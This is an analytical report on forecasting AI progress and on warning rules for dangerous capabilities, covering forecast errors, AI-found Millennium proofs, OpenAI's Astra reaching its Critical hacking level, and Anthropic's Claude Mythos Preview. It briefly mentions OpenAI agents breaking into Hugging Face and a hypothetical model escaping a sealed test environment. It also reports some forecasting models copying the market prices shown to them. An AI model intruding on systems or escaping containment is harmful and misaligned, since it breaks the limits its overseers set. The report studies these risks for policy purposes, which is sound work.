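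LEAP's forecasts for programming were too low. In late 2025 its median expert predicted that the best score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of difficult coding problems, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, and concludes that the median expert was "substantially underestimating" progress.

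But that test had only 15 problems, and GPT-5.2 solved five. A model with a true success rate of 14% would solve five or more by luck about 5% of the time. A commenter on the institute's post also noted that earlier models had solved three of the problems between them, though none had solved more than one. GPT-5.2 therefore added only two to the total. The experts' forecasts were probably too low, but the test is too small to show by how much.

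The next miss concerned METR's time horizon, this time at an 80% success rate. The record was 1.5 hours when LEAP opened a survey on 20 April 2026, and the median expert predicted 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May METR added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 3 hours 6 minutes, according to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in 255 days implies a doubling time of about seven months, which would put a 3.1-hour horizon in early December. Mythos Preview was therefore almost seven months early, although no model had yet exceeded the year-end forecast. AISI's doubling time of 4.2 months would have given a year-end forecast of about 6 hours.

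In the 2022 tournament, the median forecast was much more accurate than a typical individual's. But across all 38 questions, the institute found no evidence that the median beat a simple extrapolation of the current trend. Many of those questions were about slow-moving quantities outside AI, which extrapolation tends to predict well.

### What forecasters had said about the great open problems

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for a solution to each of seven Millennium Prize Problems. Mathematicians had solved only one by the autumn of 2026, when AI companies claimed to have solved two more.

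On 8 September, OpenAI announced in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) that an internal system had proved the equations for fluid flow can break down. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. He found it with an unreleased version of Claude.

The Riemann proof is better established. Alpöge wrote it in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. A day later, two organisations that specialise in such proofs certified it after running several independent checkers (Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). In December the Clay Institute had still not decided whether to award the prize, and the Oxford mathematician James Maynard said that no human yet fully understood the proof, according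 to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

OpenAI also published a Lean version of its proof, but UA.News' *Clay Institute has not decided on $1m Riemann hypothesis prize* relays a BBC report that people have not verified it with the same confidence. Credit is also disputed. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University says OpenAI began only after hearing about related work by him and Alpöge. OpenAI says its researchers and agents saw none of that work before its release (The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem*, 2026). On 20 November, Buckmaster and Alpöge announced a stronger Navier–Stokes result, which nobody outside their team had checked when Hindustan Times published *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations*.

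Forecasters had thought such results possible but unlikely so soon. In August and September 2025, LEAP's median expert gave AI a 10% chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, a Millennium problem by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. A quarter of the experts put the 2030 figure at 50% or more. In July 2025, traders in a play-money market, *Will Artificial Intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem before 2030?*, put the chance at 31%. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Zvi quotes the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that a week before the proof, forecasters still expected the hypothesis to be proved in 2035.

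Low forecasts are sometimes right. On Metaculus, 73 people answered *Will an AI system solve one of the remaining Millennium Prize Problems*, a question by clearthis and Caracoa. Their median forecast was a 1% chance that this would happen before July 2025, and it did not happen.

LEAP didn't ask about 2026, so calculating how unexpected the Riemann proof was under its forecast requires an assumption. If the 20% chance of a solution by the end of 2030 is spread evenly over the period, the chance by 20 November 2026 was about 5%, which makes the proof a 4.3-bit surprise. However, the institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* explains that a problem counts as solved only when the Clay Institute says so, at least two years after publication. For a forecaster who noticed this rule, the 20% was the chance of a proof by the end of 2028, which reduces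 the surprise to about 3.7 bits.

Dan Mayland, the superforecaster in that interview, did notice it. He gave only a 2% chance for 2027, but 40% for 2030, twice the panel's figure. The largest influence on his forecast was an early 2025 statement by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, that his company might be a year and a half from solving one of the problems. Many of LEAP's more cautious experts dismissed such statements or didn't mention them. But insiders can be surprised too. OpenAI set its model to work on all six open problems, and its researcher Noam Brown said, "We didn't expect it to solve any".

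The two-year rule would make LEAP's question useless as an alarm, because officials who waited for its official answer would not send a warning about the Riemann proof before late 2028.

### Forecasts that moved later

A small group on Metaculus had been forecasting when an AI system, working independently, would solve a Millennium problem and have the proof published in a peer-reviewed journal. In January 2025 the median forecast on Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) was December 2033. By August 2025 it had moved to August 2035, and by June 2026 to December 2035.

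A median forecast can move later even when forecasters learn nothing new. If an event is equally likely in every month, each month that passes without it pushes the median back by a month. Seventeen months passed between the first forecast and the last, and the median moved back by 24 months. The forecasters therefore behaved as if they had seen no relevant progress, or slightly discouraging news. Yet in that time AI systems won Olympiad gold and the best ECI scores stayed close to their rising trend line.

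Only 14 to 18 people took part, so one or two newcomers could have caused much of the change. The question also grouped all dates before 2030, and the June 2026 forecast gave that period a 26.5% chance, or 1.9 bits of surprise, so it can't show how surprising a solution in 2026 would be compared with one in 2029. Alpöge's proof may not count, because he guided Claude towards the successful approach.

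### An alarm that sounds constantly

Suppose a panel's forecasts are always too low by exactly their margin of error. Half of all ordinary results will then exceed the margin. An office that checks twenty results a year would expect ten alarms, compared with one if the forecasts were sound. After a few months, a rival government would probably stop reading the notices, including any that reported a truly unexpected gain.

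Officials can learn from repeated alarms that their advisers are too cautious, but little about the particular model that triggered the latest alarm.

The bias also seems specific to certain subjects. The 2022 forecasters expected far more progress on green hydrogen and on capturing carbon dioxide from the air than occurred. Officials therefore can't assume that forecasters underestimate technological progress in general.

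Adding a panel's average past error to its next forecast works only while that error stays the same. If results have beaten the panel's median by 8 points on average, officials would raise its next median by 8 points. But forecasters learn. The institute asked LEAP's members in mid-2025, and again nine months later, to rate AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale. The average forecast rose by 0.20 levels among experts and 0.39 among superforecasters. As forecasters correct themselves, adding a fixed correction would eventually make the baseline too high, and officials would miss real jumps.

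For quantities with a good record, the correction may also make the panel redundant. Replacing the panel's seven-month doubling time with the observed 4.2 months makes its forecast the same as the trend line. The correction would be more useful for one-off events such as proofs, but there are too few of those to estimate it. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave the four AI outcomes an average chance of 9.7%, and all four happened, but that isn't enough to tell whether a future forecast of 10% should be raised to 30% or 90%.

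### Giving more weight to better forecasters

A panel could give more weight to people who have been right before, instead of correcting everyone. Good evidence from outside AI supports this. *Crowd Prediction Systems* (2016) compared crowds of top forecasters with crowds of weaker ones three times as large. The top forecasters had a large and robust advantage in both polls and markets, and the choice between a poll and a market mattered much less. *Forecasting forecaster accuracy* found that psychological tests help identify good forecasters at first, but past performance becomes the better guide as results accumulate.

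A good forecasting record in geopolitics may not carry over to AI. The superforecasters had earned their title on other subjects, and they did worse than the specialists on the four AI outcomes. In Steinhardt's contests, superforecasters from the company Hypermind underestimated progress the most, while the Metaculus crowd and Steinhardt himself were the best calibrated. Superforecasters may no longer expect slower progress than others do. When LEAP asked in spring 2026 when a model would complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success, the median superforecaster said 2028 and the median expert said 2030.

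The weights should therefore be based on performance on AI questions, but identifying the best forecasters took *Crowd Prediction Systems* hundreds of questions over several years. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* proposes frequent tournaments on milestones six to 24 months away, which would build a track record faster. Even perfect weights can't correct a mistake that every group makes. Giving the specialists all the weight on the Olympiad gold question would have reduced the surprise from 5.4 bits to 3.5, which is still enough to set off a 3-bit alarm.

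### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems have recently become very good at general forecasting. On 5 September 2026, an AI system won the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest covering a wide variety of events, and others came second and fifth. An analysis by the Forecasting Research Institute in July had suggested that AI matched superforecasters, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* agrees about ordinary questions but notes that nobody has shown the same skill on conditional questions, such as how a new policy would change the odds of an event.

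*AI forecasting in 2026*, a synthesis of Metaculus's contests between bots and people, finds that professional forecasters still outperform bots. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* points out that some models copied the market prices they were shown on ForecastBench. The forecasts from OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a 0.994 correlation with those prices. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in this criticism, but it is quoting the benchmark's managers.

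Forecasting AI progress is a harder test. In *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models* (2025), Park, Mendes and colleagues gave models a description of a benchmark, without its name or results, and asked them to predict what GPT-4 or GPT-4o had scored on it. On tests from 2025 papers, GPT-5's predictions were off by 14.8 points on average, while guessing the average score every time was off by 23.0. Seven doctoral students who made 20 predictions each were off by 19.6, and GPT-5 was more accurate than they were on the same questions.

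That is an advantage, but the forecasts are poor at flagging unexpected gains. If the errors follow a bell curve, an average error of 14.8 points means a 90% margin of about 30 points. A model expected to score 60% would have to score above 90% for the result to count as unexpected. GPT-5 was better at predicting which of two parts of a benchmark would be harder, so officials could use such forecasts to choose tests that a new model is unlikely to pass.

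AI forecasters may also share the human bias. Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, tested six models on 4,760 scientific advances from eight fields. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 was right 49.1% of the time about whether an advance would happen by a given date, while answering "no" every time would have been right 57% of the time. All six models predicted dates that were too late on average, GPT-5.4 by nine and a half months. These general models lacked the research tools and special data that commercial forecasting systems use, so the best current systems may do better.

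The owners of an AI forecaster can restrict it to old data, ask it about events whose outcomes they know, and measure its bias over thousands of questions, which no one can do with a panel. They could also ask it for a new forecast every day, which would avoid the guesswork about what LEAP expected for November 2026. But many of these systems run on models from OpenAI and Anthropic. A Chinese official may not accept a forecast of an American model's abilities from another American model, and a panel's main attraction was that its forecasts belonged to neither side.

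### Questions that nobody asked

A panel, like a developer, has no baseline for an ability that nobody has asked it about. If a model escaped from a sealed test environment, the panel's forecasts could not show that this was unexpected unless someone had asked beforehand how likely it was.

Even when someone does ask a question, its wording matters. Mayland warns that a vague question can produce "100 people forecasting 100 different questions". LEAP had this problem with a question about how fast AI would advance by 2030. The average expert thought that 23% of the panel would eventually say that the "rapid" scenario matched events best. According to a comment on the institute's *Introducing LEAP*, it first reported this figure as a probability and changed the text after readers objected. An official who had converted the 23% into 2.1 bits would have got a meaningless number, because the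 23% was not a probability.

Governments could reduce the problem by commissioning questions together. They would ask about the abilities they most fear, request a probability for each quarter, and use an independent tester's results to resolve the questions within days. They would also have to decide which questions to publish, because anyone reading a detailed list of feared abilities, including the other governments, could see where each government feels weakest.

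## The case for fixed danger thresholds instead of surprise

The five baselines so far all compare a result with what somebody expected, but a model that can break into a hospital's network is just as dangerous if every forecaster expected it. A riverside town evacuates when the water reaches a mark on the gauge, whether or not the weather service forecast the rain. Similarly, an *absolute trigger* for AI is a rule to issue a warning when a model reaches a capability threshold.

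With fixed danger thresholds, two governments that distrust each other wouldn't have to agree on a trend line, trust a company's private prediction or guess what the other side's intelligence service believes. Notices based on these thresholds would also be more useful. A defence ministry that learns a model can break into well-protected computers by itself knows what to protect, but it can do little if it learns only that a model is five months ahead of trend.

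### Tripwires

Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, made an early attempt to work out where the thresholds should be. He starts from a type of promise that AI companies had begun to make: if a model has a certain ability, certain protections must be in place, and the company will delay the model if they aren't. He calls the ability in such a promise a *tripwire capability*. By December 2024 Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had all published fairly detailed policies of this kind, but with little explanation of how they had chosen their thresholds. Karnofsky proposed five criteria:

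- There is a plausible way for the ability to cause harm beyond the risks society already faces.
- Reducing the risk could require difficult protections, such as keeping skilled thieves from stealing the model. If a cheap fix exists, the company can apply it straight away.
- The possible damage is very high. Karnofsky looked for a real chance of losses above $100 billion, or a substantial chance of losses above $10 billion.
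- The description is precise enough to guide the design of a test.
- The ability might emerge fairly soon.

The damage criterion has to account for society's response. AI-assisted fraud might fail it because banks could improve their detection after the first incidents. Karnofsky settled on six candidates. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, one covering advice to non-experts and the other covering help for state programmes with moderate resources. Two concern hacking, and the last two are much cheaper mass persuasion and the automation of AI research.

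He also proposed pairing each tripwire with a *limit eval*, the hardest relevant test that anyone could run in practice. For biological weapons, a model might have to guide an amateur through a harmless laboratory task as difficult as making the weapon. Such a test is slow and expensive, so developers would mostly use easier ones, chosen so that a model that fails them would almost certainly fail the limit eval too. A model that passes the limit eval might still be unable to cause a disaster outside the laboratory, but no practical test could settle whether it could. Karnofsky argues that the developer should then act as though the danger may well be real.

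When officials draw up the list, they still need a forecast of which abilities might emerge soon, but they don't need one each time a company tests a model.

### The thresholds that companies use

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels for each of three dangers. It covers severe harm, which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

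| Danger | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives people with basic training meaningful help in creating known threats | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or carries out the whole engineering process for a biological threat without human help |
| Hacking | Removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating attacks on reasonably well-protected targets | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many hardened, critical systems without human help, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a general goal |
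| AI research | Is equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant | Fully automates AI research, as shown by a superhuman research agent or by several months of progress at five times the 2024 pace |

OpenAI must have strong safeguards before it releases a model rated High. For a model rated Critical, it also needs strong safeguards during development, and it must halt further development until it has specified them.

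Anthropic similarly distinguishes its CB-1 threshold, for help with known chemical and biological weapons, from CB-2, for help with novel ones. An older Anthropic policy, which Karnofsky quotes, measured added risk against what people could already do with search engines and textbooks.

These thresholds still involve comparisons, but the baseline is fixed. OpenAI compares a model's help in biology with the tools available in 2021, and its help in research with how OpenAI's staff worked in 2024. Comparing each model only with its predecessor could miss a large gain made in small steps, and a fixed baseline avoids this problem. A threshold for speed can also be fixed, because five times the pace of 2024 is the same pace whatever forecasters expect.

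### GPT-6 Astra reaches Critical

OpenAI first treated a model as having reached the High level for hacking in February 2026, and GPT-5.6 Sol, its flagship model in July, was still at that level. In early August the company spent a few days testing an unreleased model called Astra. On the night of 6 August it concluded that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level, and announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules, began monitoring all use of Astra as an agent, and promised to let government agencies test the model.

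The possible crossing came weeks after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gave both events as reasons for tightening safeguards throughout training. Astra was not involved in the break-in, but OpenAI stopped some of its training, along with other work, for two weeks afterwards. The company held back a large reinforcement learning run for longer, until 28 August.

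On 1 September, OpenAI said in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra met the Critical threshold. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the company released the model two days later but gave only a small group of testers access to its most advanced hacking abilities.

The first piece of evidence was Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws that a model must turn into working attacks. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 78.5%, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s new Astra model can code better*. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that Astra's score may be inflated because some old flaws were probably in its training data. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given and broke in using a different one it had memorized. OpenAI therefore built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more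 recently. Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

OpenAI's own experts then had Astra attack a browser and an operating system, both widely used and *hardened* (given extra protections against attack by their makers). The experts supervised but could not offer ideas. After 29 hours, Astra broke through the defences of a browser version that turned out to lack some of the usual protections. It needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. On the operating system, it went from an ordinary user's permissions to full control within 12 hours.

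Irregular, an outside security company, got more mixed results. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges in attacking real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

This could count as Critical or High, depending on how one reads the definition. One browser and one operating system may not count as "many" systems, and there is no agreement on how much protection makes a system hardened. OpenAI chose the cautious reading, which seems right given what its experts saw, but a company that wanted to avoid the Critical label could have used Irregular's results to argue for High.

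OpenAI also judged for itself what the label required. The framework called for halting development until OpenAI had specified safeguards for a Critical model, but in August the company paused only the Astra work that fell short of its new controls. This partial pause may satisfy the rule if the new controls were the missing safeguards, but a foreign government would have had to trust OpenAI that they were.

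### Would surprise have produced a warning?

A relative trigger based on the ECI would not have produced a warning, because Astra was only about a month and a half ahead of trend, well within the margin of error. The Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis, another general measure, shows even less of a leap. Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Astra the same score as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, and OODA Loop's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis benchmarks* describes its performance as similar to GPT-5.6 Sol's. Officials relying on either index would have missed the first model that OpenAI considered capable of a new kind of cyberattack.

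A trigger based on hacking tests might have worked. Astra solved two and a half times as many of Irregular's challenges as GPT-5.6 Sol. On Sandbox Bench, an internal OpenAI test in which models try to break through software like that used in the company's own systems, Astra succeeded on 10 of 22 targets and GPT-5.6 Sol on one. But officials would have needed a forecast for each test to call these gains unexpected.

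The absolute trigger gave the public 25 days' notice of the declaration and 27 days' notice of the release. OpenAI had already built and tested the model, so this was not a forecast. The notice came early because OpenAI spoke up once it could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the threshold, rather than waiting until it was sure. An agreement between governments should use the same standard, or the first weeks of warning will be spent confirming the result.

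### What thresholds miss

A threshold covers only the danger it names. The first version of OpenAI's framework had a Critical level for persuasion, for a model that could convince almost anyone to act on a belief it had planted. OpenAI dropped the category in 2025, saying that persuasion didn't fit its definition of severe harm. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, thezvi finds this unconvincing, and persuasion was also one of Karnofsky's six tripwires. If a model suddenly became much more persuasive, OpenAI's current thresholds would not require anyone to report it.

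Many unlisted leaps are harmless. *Three LLM inflection points in twelve months* (Willison, 2026) describes sudden improvements in programming, 3D modelling and the design of computer games. In August 2026 Willison still found AI-made games dull. After Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September, he told the model to make one of his games more fun, and it did so after 12 hours of testing and rebalancing. Governments don't need urgent notice of a gain like that. But Willison points out that robots need the spatial skills used in 3D modelling, so a leap in a harmless subject can be an early sign of a more worrying leap.

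The definitions are also hard to apply in borderline cases. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* calls the High threshold for hacking vague and the Critical one extremely high. It objects that the High definition requires a model to automate an attack, though a model might give human hackers enormous help before it could do that. The biology threshold is hard to apply too, even with a numerical score. OpenAI tests hands-on laboratory knowledge with 60 questions and treats 80%, the experts' consensus score, as a sign of High ability. Astra scored 63%, but it had refused to answer many of the questions. Counting every refusal as a correct answer raises the score to 90%. OpenAI uses the higher figure, which is the safer choice, but whether Astra reaches 80% depends on how refusals are scored.

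Once a model reaches the top level, the levels no longer show later gains. OpenAI has no level above Critical, and thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that the company's next major models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, are also Critical for hacking. A future model could be ten times better at breaking into power grids and still have the same label. Officials could add higher levels, but they would have to do so before a model reached them.

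The most serious objection is that hospitals and power companies have no chance to prepare if the first notice arrives when a model already has the dangerous ability. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* says misuse is less of a worry for models that run on the company's own computers, because people should notice small attacks before large ones happen, and the company can then withdraw the model. But nobody can withdraw a model that thieves have copied or whose parameters are public, and even with a hosted model, the large attack might come first.

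### Counting the warning time left

A big jump below the threshold can use up the time that everyone was counting on, so a rule should keep track of that time. If scores rise steadily,

warning time in months = 12 × (threshold − current level) ÷ slope per year

Suppose two governments agree on a threshold of 170 on some index. The best model scores 160, and scores are rising by 15 points a year, so the threshold is 12 × 10 ÷ 15 = 8 months away. After two months of ordinary progress, the best score would be 162.5, and six months would be left. If a company instead releases a model that scores 166 at that point, only 12 × 4 ÷ 15 = 3.2 months are left. The jump has removed 2.8 months of warning, nearly half of what remained, but an absolute trigger would not be set off because 166 is still below 170.

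The model is 3.5 points above its expected score, and progress is 1.25 points a month, so the model is also 2.8 months ahead of the trend line. The lost warning time is therefore the same as the usual measure of surprise, and the threshold adds a way to judge whether that surprise matters.

A combined rule might require a notice when a model reaches the threshold, or when a release removes at least two months of warning and leaves less than six months. The table applies this rule to four invented releases. Three happen in month 2, and the one that crosses the threshold on schedule happens in month 8.

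| Release | Threshold | Score | Months left | Months lost | Notice? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary progress | 170 | 163 | 5.6 | 0.4 | No |
| Jump close to the threshold | 170 | 166 | 3.2 | 2.8 | Yes |
| Same jump, distant danger | 200 | 166 | 27.2 | 2.8 | No |
| Crossing on schedule | 170 | 170 | 0 | 0 | Yes |

A trigger based only on surprise would treat the two jumps alike and miss the danger threshold that was crossed on schedule. The six-month limit in the rule should reflect how long it takes to prepare. If power companies need five months to repair their systems, six months is enough time but 3.2 months is not.

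Warning time can also shrink without a surprising model. If the best score is 162.5, as expected, but new data show that the slope is now 20 points a year, the crossing is 4.5 months away instead of six. The governments should recalculate whenever they redraw the trend line. They should also measure lost warning time from the crossing date they last agreed on, so that several small losses can together trigger a notice.

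The rule's biggest practical weakness is noise. Epoch AI gives Claude Fable 5 an ECI score of 162.5, with a 90% range from 159.3 to 165.8. An error of 3.2 points equals about 2.6 months of progress at 15 points a year, almost as much as the whole loss in the example. Officials could ask for a second test before sending a notice, which would use up some of the time they were trying to save, or they could send it at once and accept more false alarms.

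They would also need a scale that measures the danger. A general index won't work, as the Astra case showed. A graded set of hacking challenges like Irregular's would be better, with the threshold set at solving, say, half of the hardest ones. But neither Astra nor GPT-5.6 Sol solved any of the hardest challenges. Until a model solves a few, no one can extrapolate a trend or calculate the warning time, and by then the danger may be close.

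## One model judged by every baseline: Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, describing a "striking leap" over its previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6. It gave access not to the public but only to selected organisations that would use the model to defend important software, in a programme called Project Glasswing. Within weeks, other analysts were arguing that Mythos Preview was about as good as anyone following the trend should have expected. Both sides supported their claims with figures, but they compared the model with different baselines.

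### Anthropic's own trend

Anthropic tracks its progress with its own version of the ECI, the Anthropic ECI (AECI). It uses Epoch AI's method and combines Epoch AI's scores with Anthropic's own test results, covering about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Few models and benchmarks appear in both Epoch AI's data and Anthropic's, so AECI scores aren't directly comparable with public ECI scores. For example, Opus 4.6 scores 155.2 on the public index and about 152.5 on Anthropic's.

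To check whether the pace of progress had changed, Anthropic fitted a two-piece line through the models that had set its own records. It tried the break at each of the three models before Mythos Preview, and the later slope came out between 1.86 and 4.3 times the earlier one. The position of the break has a large effect because the same jump looks steeper over a shorter period. With the break at Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, the slope rises from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year. With the break at Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, it rises from 15.7 to 67.4, but the later piece then covers only two months and adds only one model.

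Anthropic calculated its error bars by rescoring the models 100 times, each time using a random 80% of the benchmarks, and taking the range that held 95% of the results. These error bars show how much a score depends on particular tests, but they can't show whether the whole list favours Mythos Preview's strengths, because every recalculation draws on that same list. That is why Anthropic calls benchmark selection its greatest uncertainty. It used the tests its staff regularly track, and acknowledges that this is a selection too.

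Most of the benchmarks were too easy for Mythos Preview, which widened the error bars. Under the index's S-shaped formula, going from 97% to 98% on a test implies about ten times as much added ability as going from 50% to 51%. A few faulty questions can therefore greatly change the estimate for a very strong model.

The model's distance from a single line is easier to interpret than a slope ratio. Anthropic gave that distance in the system card for Claude Opus 4.7, which it released nine days after announcing Mythos Preview. It fitted a straight line through eight record-setting models up to Opus 4.6, with a slope of 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above the line and Opus 4.7 was 1.0 above it:

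Mythos Preview: 12 × 5.8 ÷ 13.6 ≈ 5.1 months ahead

Opus 4.7: 12 × 1.0 ÷ 13.6 ≈ 0.9 months ahead

Anthropic considered Opus 4.7's lead within normal variation. If the line's margin of error were the same as the upper margin on Epoch AI's public line, about 5.5 points, Mythos Preview's surprise would be 5.8 ÷ 5.5 ≈ 1.05, barely enough to count. The two scales differ, so this is a rough guide.

### The public trend

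*How good is Mythos?*, an analysis from May 2026, makes the most detailed case that the model was close to trend. It objects mainly that Anthropic's chart includes only Anthropic's models. The analysis used Epoch AI's published code to estimate a public ECI score of 160.35 from the benchmarks Anthropic had reported. That score is about one month ahead of trend, with a range from one month behind to 3.7 months ahead.

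A second estimate replaced the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified with a better one and added several others. It gave 161.5 points, or two months ahead, with a range of 0.3 to 4.5 months. Neither estimate reaches the nearly five-month lead needed to count as unexpected under Epoch AI's margin. The writer Ramez Naam also found a smaller jump when he had Claude convert Anthropic's scores to the public scale, although at least one of the converted scores doesn't match the published figure.

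A company whose models usually trail the industry can rise well above its own trend and still be close to the industry's. If the industry's trend starts at GPT-5's 150 points and rises 15 points a year, it reaches about 157.5 in early February, when Opus 4.6 came out with 155.2, nearly two months behind. The two estimates for Mythos Preview are between one and five weeks ahead of the same trend. Two or three of the five months by which Mythos Preview beat Anthropic's own trend may therefore reflect Anthropic catching up with its competitors.

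*How good is Mythos?* also objects to the date used for Mythos Preview. It dates other models by their public release, but had to use the announcement date for this one. If the public had received the model two months after the announcement, its lead would have been two months smaller. The date could also be earlier, because Anthropic's staff had been using an early version since 24 February, six weeks before the announcement, though that version was weaker than the final one.

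### The trend in hacking

Anthropic withheld the model largely because of its hacking skills, so a hacking index may be a better test than a general one. On Epoch AI's index of hacking benchmarks, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% range of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was three months ahead, with a range of 1 to 5. If the margin is the distance from each estimate to the bottom of its range, the surprise is 7 ÷ 4 ≈ 1.8 for Mythos Preview and 3 ÷ 2 = 1.5 for GPT-5.5. Both models were unexpected by that standard.

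A month earlier, *How good is Mythos?* had pooled the hacking results then available and estimated that Mythos Preview was only 0.75 months ahead, or 2.6 months at the optimistic end of its range. It put GPT-5.5 slightly further ahead, at 1.4 months.

Part of the disagreement is about which version of the model people tested. Some of the first results came from an early version of Mythos Preview, which Epoch AI found to be very close to GPT-5.5. The version Anthropic gave its partners in April was much stronger.

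The two analyses also disagree about CyberGym, a benchmark in which a model must reproduce known flaws in real software from a short description. Mythos Preview scored 83.1% and GPT-5.5 81.8%, almost exactly on trend, and *How good is Mythos?* considers this the strongest evidence against a large jump. Epoch AI suspects that scores have effectively reached the test's ceiling. The best models can crash the software more than 95% of the time if any flaw counts, and they may lose points only because the instructions don't make clear that they must use a particular one. If so, CyberGym can't show how far ahead Mythos Preview was.

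Harder tests became available between the two analyses, and several of them showed big jumps. The May analysis also took the median across benchmarks, so a very large lead on a few of them would have had little effect on the result. Epoch AI's estimate is probably better for the model that Anthropic gave to partners. However, Epoch AI's index mostly measures the ability to turn a known flaw into a working attack. The evidence for a jump in finding flaws is weaker, partly because older models were already good at it.

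Mythos Preview was also the first model to finish AISI's simulated attack on a company network, completing all 32 steps in three of ten attempts. The gain looks less sudden given that Opus 4.6 had already reached step 28 in its best attempt and GPT-5.5 soon finished in two of ten. AISI cautions that the simulated network has no active defenders, so success there doesn't show that a model could break into a well-defended one. According to Epoch AI, the April version later completed a harder AISI simulation in three of ten attempts, while every other model failed all ten.

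### Compared with Opus 4.6

The gain over the previous model looks very large on one test and moderate on others. Opus 4.6 had found a set of flaws in the Firefox browser, since fixed, but had turned them into working attacks only twice in several hundred attempts. Anthropic built a test from those flaws, with some of the browser's protections removed. The Opus 4.8 system card reports a later run of that test in which Mythos Preview succeeded fully in 70.8% of 250 trials. In the original run, nearly all its successes relied on the same two flaws, but it still beat older models when Anthropic removed them from the test.

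On CyberGym, Anthropic first reported a rise from 67% for Opus 4.6 to 83% for Mythos Preview. It later revised the Opus 4.6 score to 74%, which cut the gain from 16 points to 9 without any change in the new model.

Another correction increased Mythos Preview's gain over Opus 4.6. In one Anthropic test, models try to speed up the training of a small language model. At first, Mythos Preview reached a 52-fold speed-up and Opus 4.6 a 34-fold one, a ratio of about 1.5. Anthropic then found that the test had run on different types of processor. When it repeated the test on a single type, Mythos Preview reached a 61-fold speed-up and Opus 4.6 a 31-fold one, a ratio of about 2.

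### What forecasters had expected

Anthropic's account of its decision not to release the model includes no predicted scores, so nobody outside the company can calculate how much the result surprised its developers. But early signs in training suggested that the model would be very capable, and for the first time the company spent 24 hours checking a model's behaviour before letting its staff use it widely. So by late February Anthropic expected a strong model, whatever it had expected when training began.

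The nearest thing to an outside forecast is the LEAP panel's prediction about time horizons. By that forecast, Mythos Preview was almost seven months early, though still below the year-end figure. LEAP's survey opened 13 days after Anthropic announced the model, so the experts could already have read about it. A forecast made in March might have been lower, which would have made the surprise larger.

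No government has published what it expected of Anthropic's next model, so the viewpoint of other states can't be tested here.

### Anthropic's danger thresholds

Anthropic judged Mythos Preview against four fixed thresholds:

- Opportunities for serious sabotage, which arise when people rely heavily on a model that can act by itself and has access to sensitive systems. Anthropic judged that this applied, as it had to some earlier models.
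- Help with known chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic found it hard to be sure but applied the safeguards anyway, as it had with similar models.
- Help with novel chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic judged that the model had not crossed this threshold, because it was weak at open-ended scientific reasoning and at telling practical plans from impractical ones.
- Speeding up AI research enough to fit two years of progress into one. Anthropic judged that the model had not crossed this one either, but with less confidence than for any earlier model.

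Anthropic could not base the last judgement on automated tests, because Mythos Preview had beaten the human standard on almost all of them, so it relied mainly on its staff's experience of using the model. In a survey of 18 employees, one thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on its scaffold.

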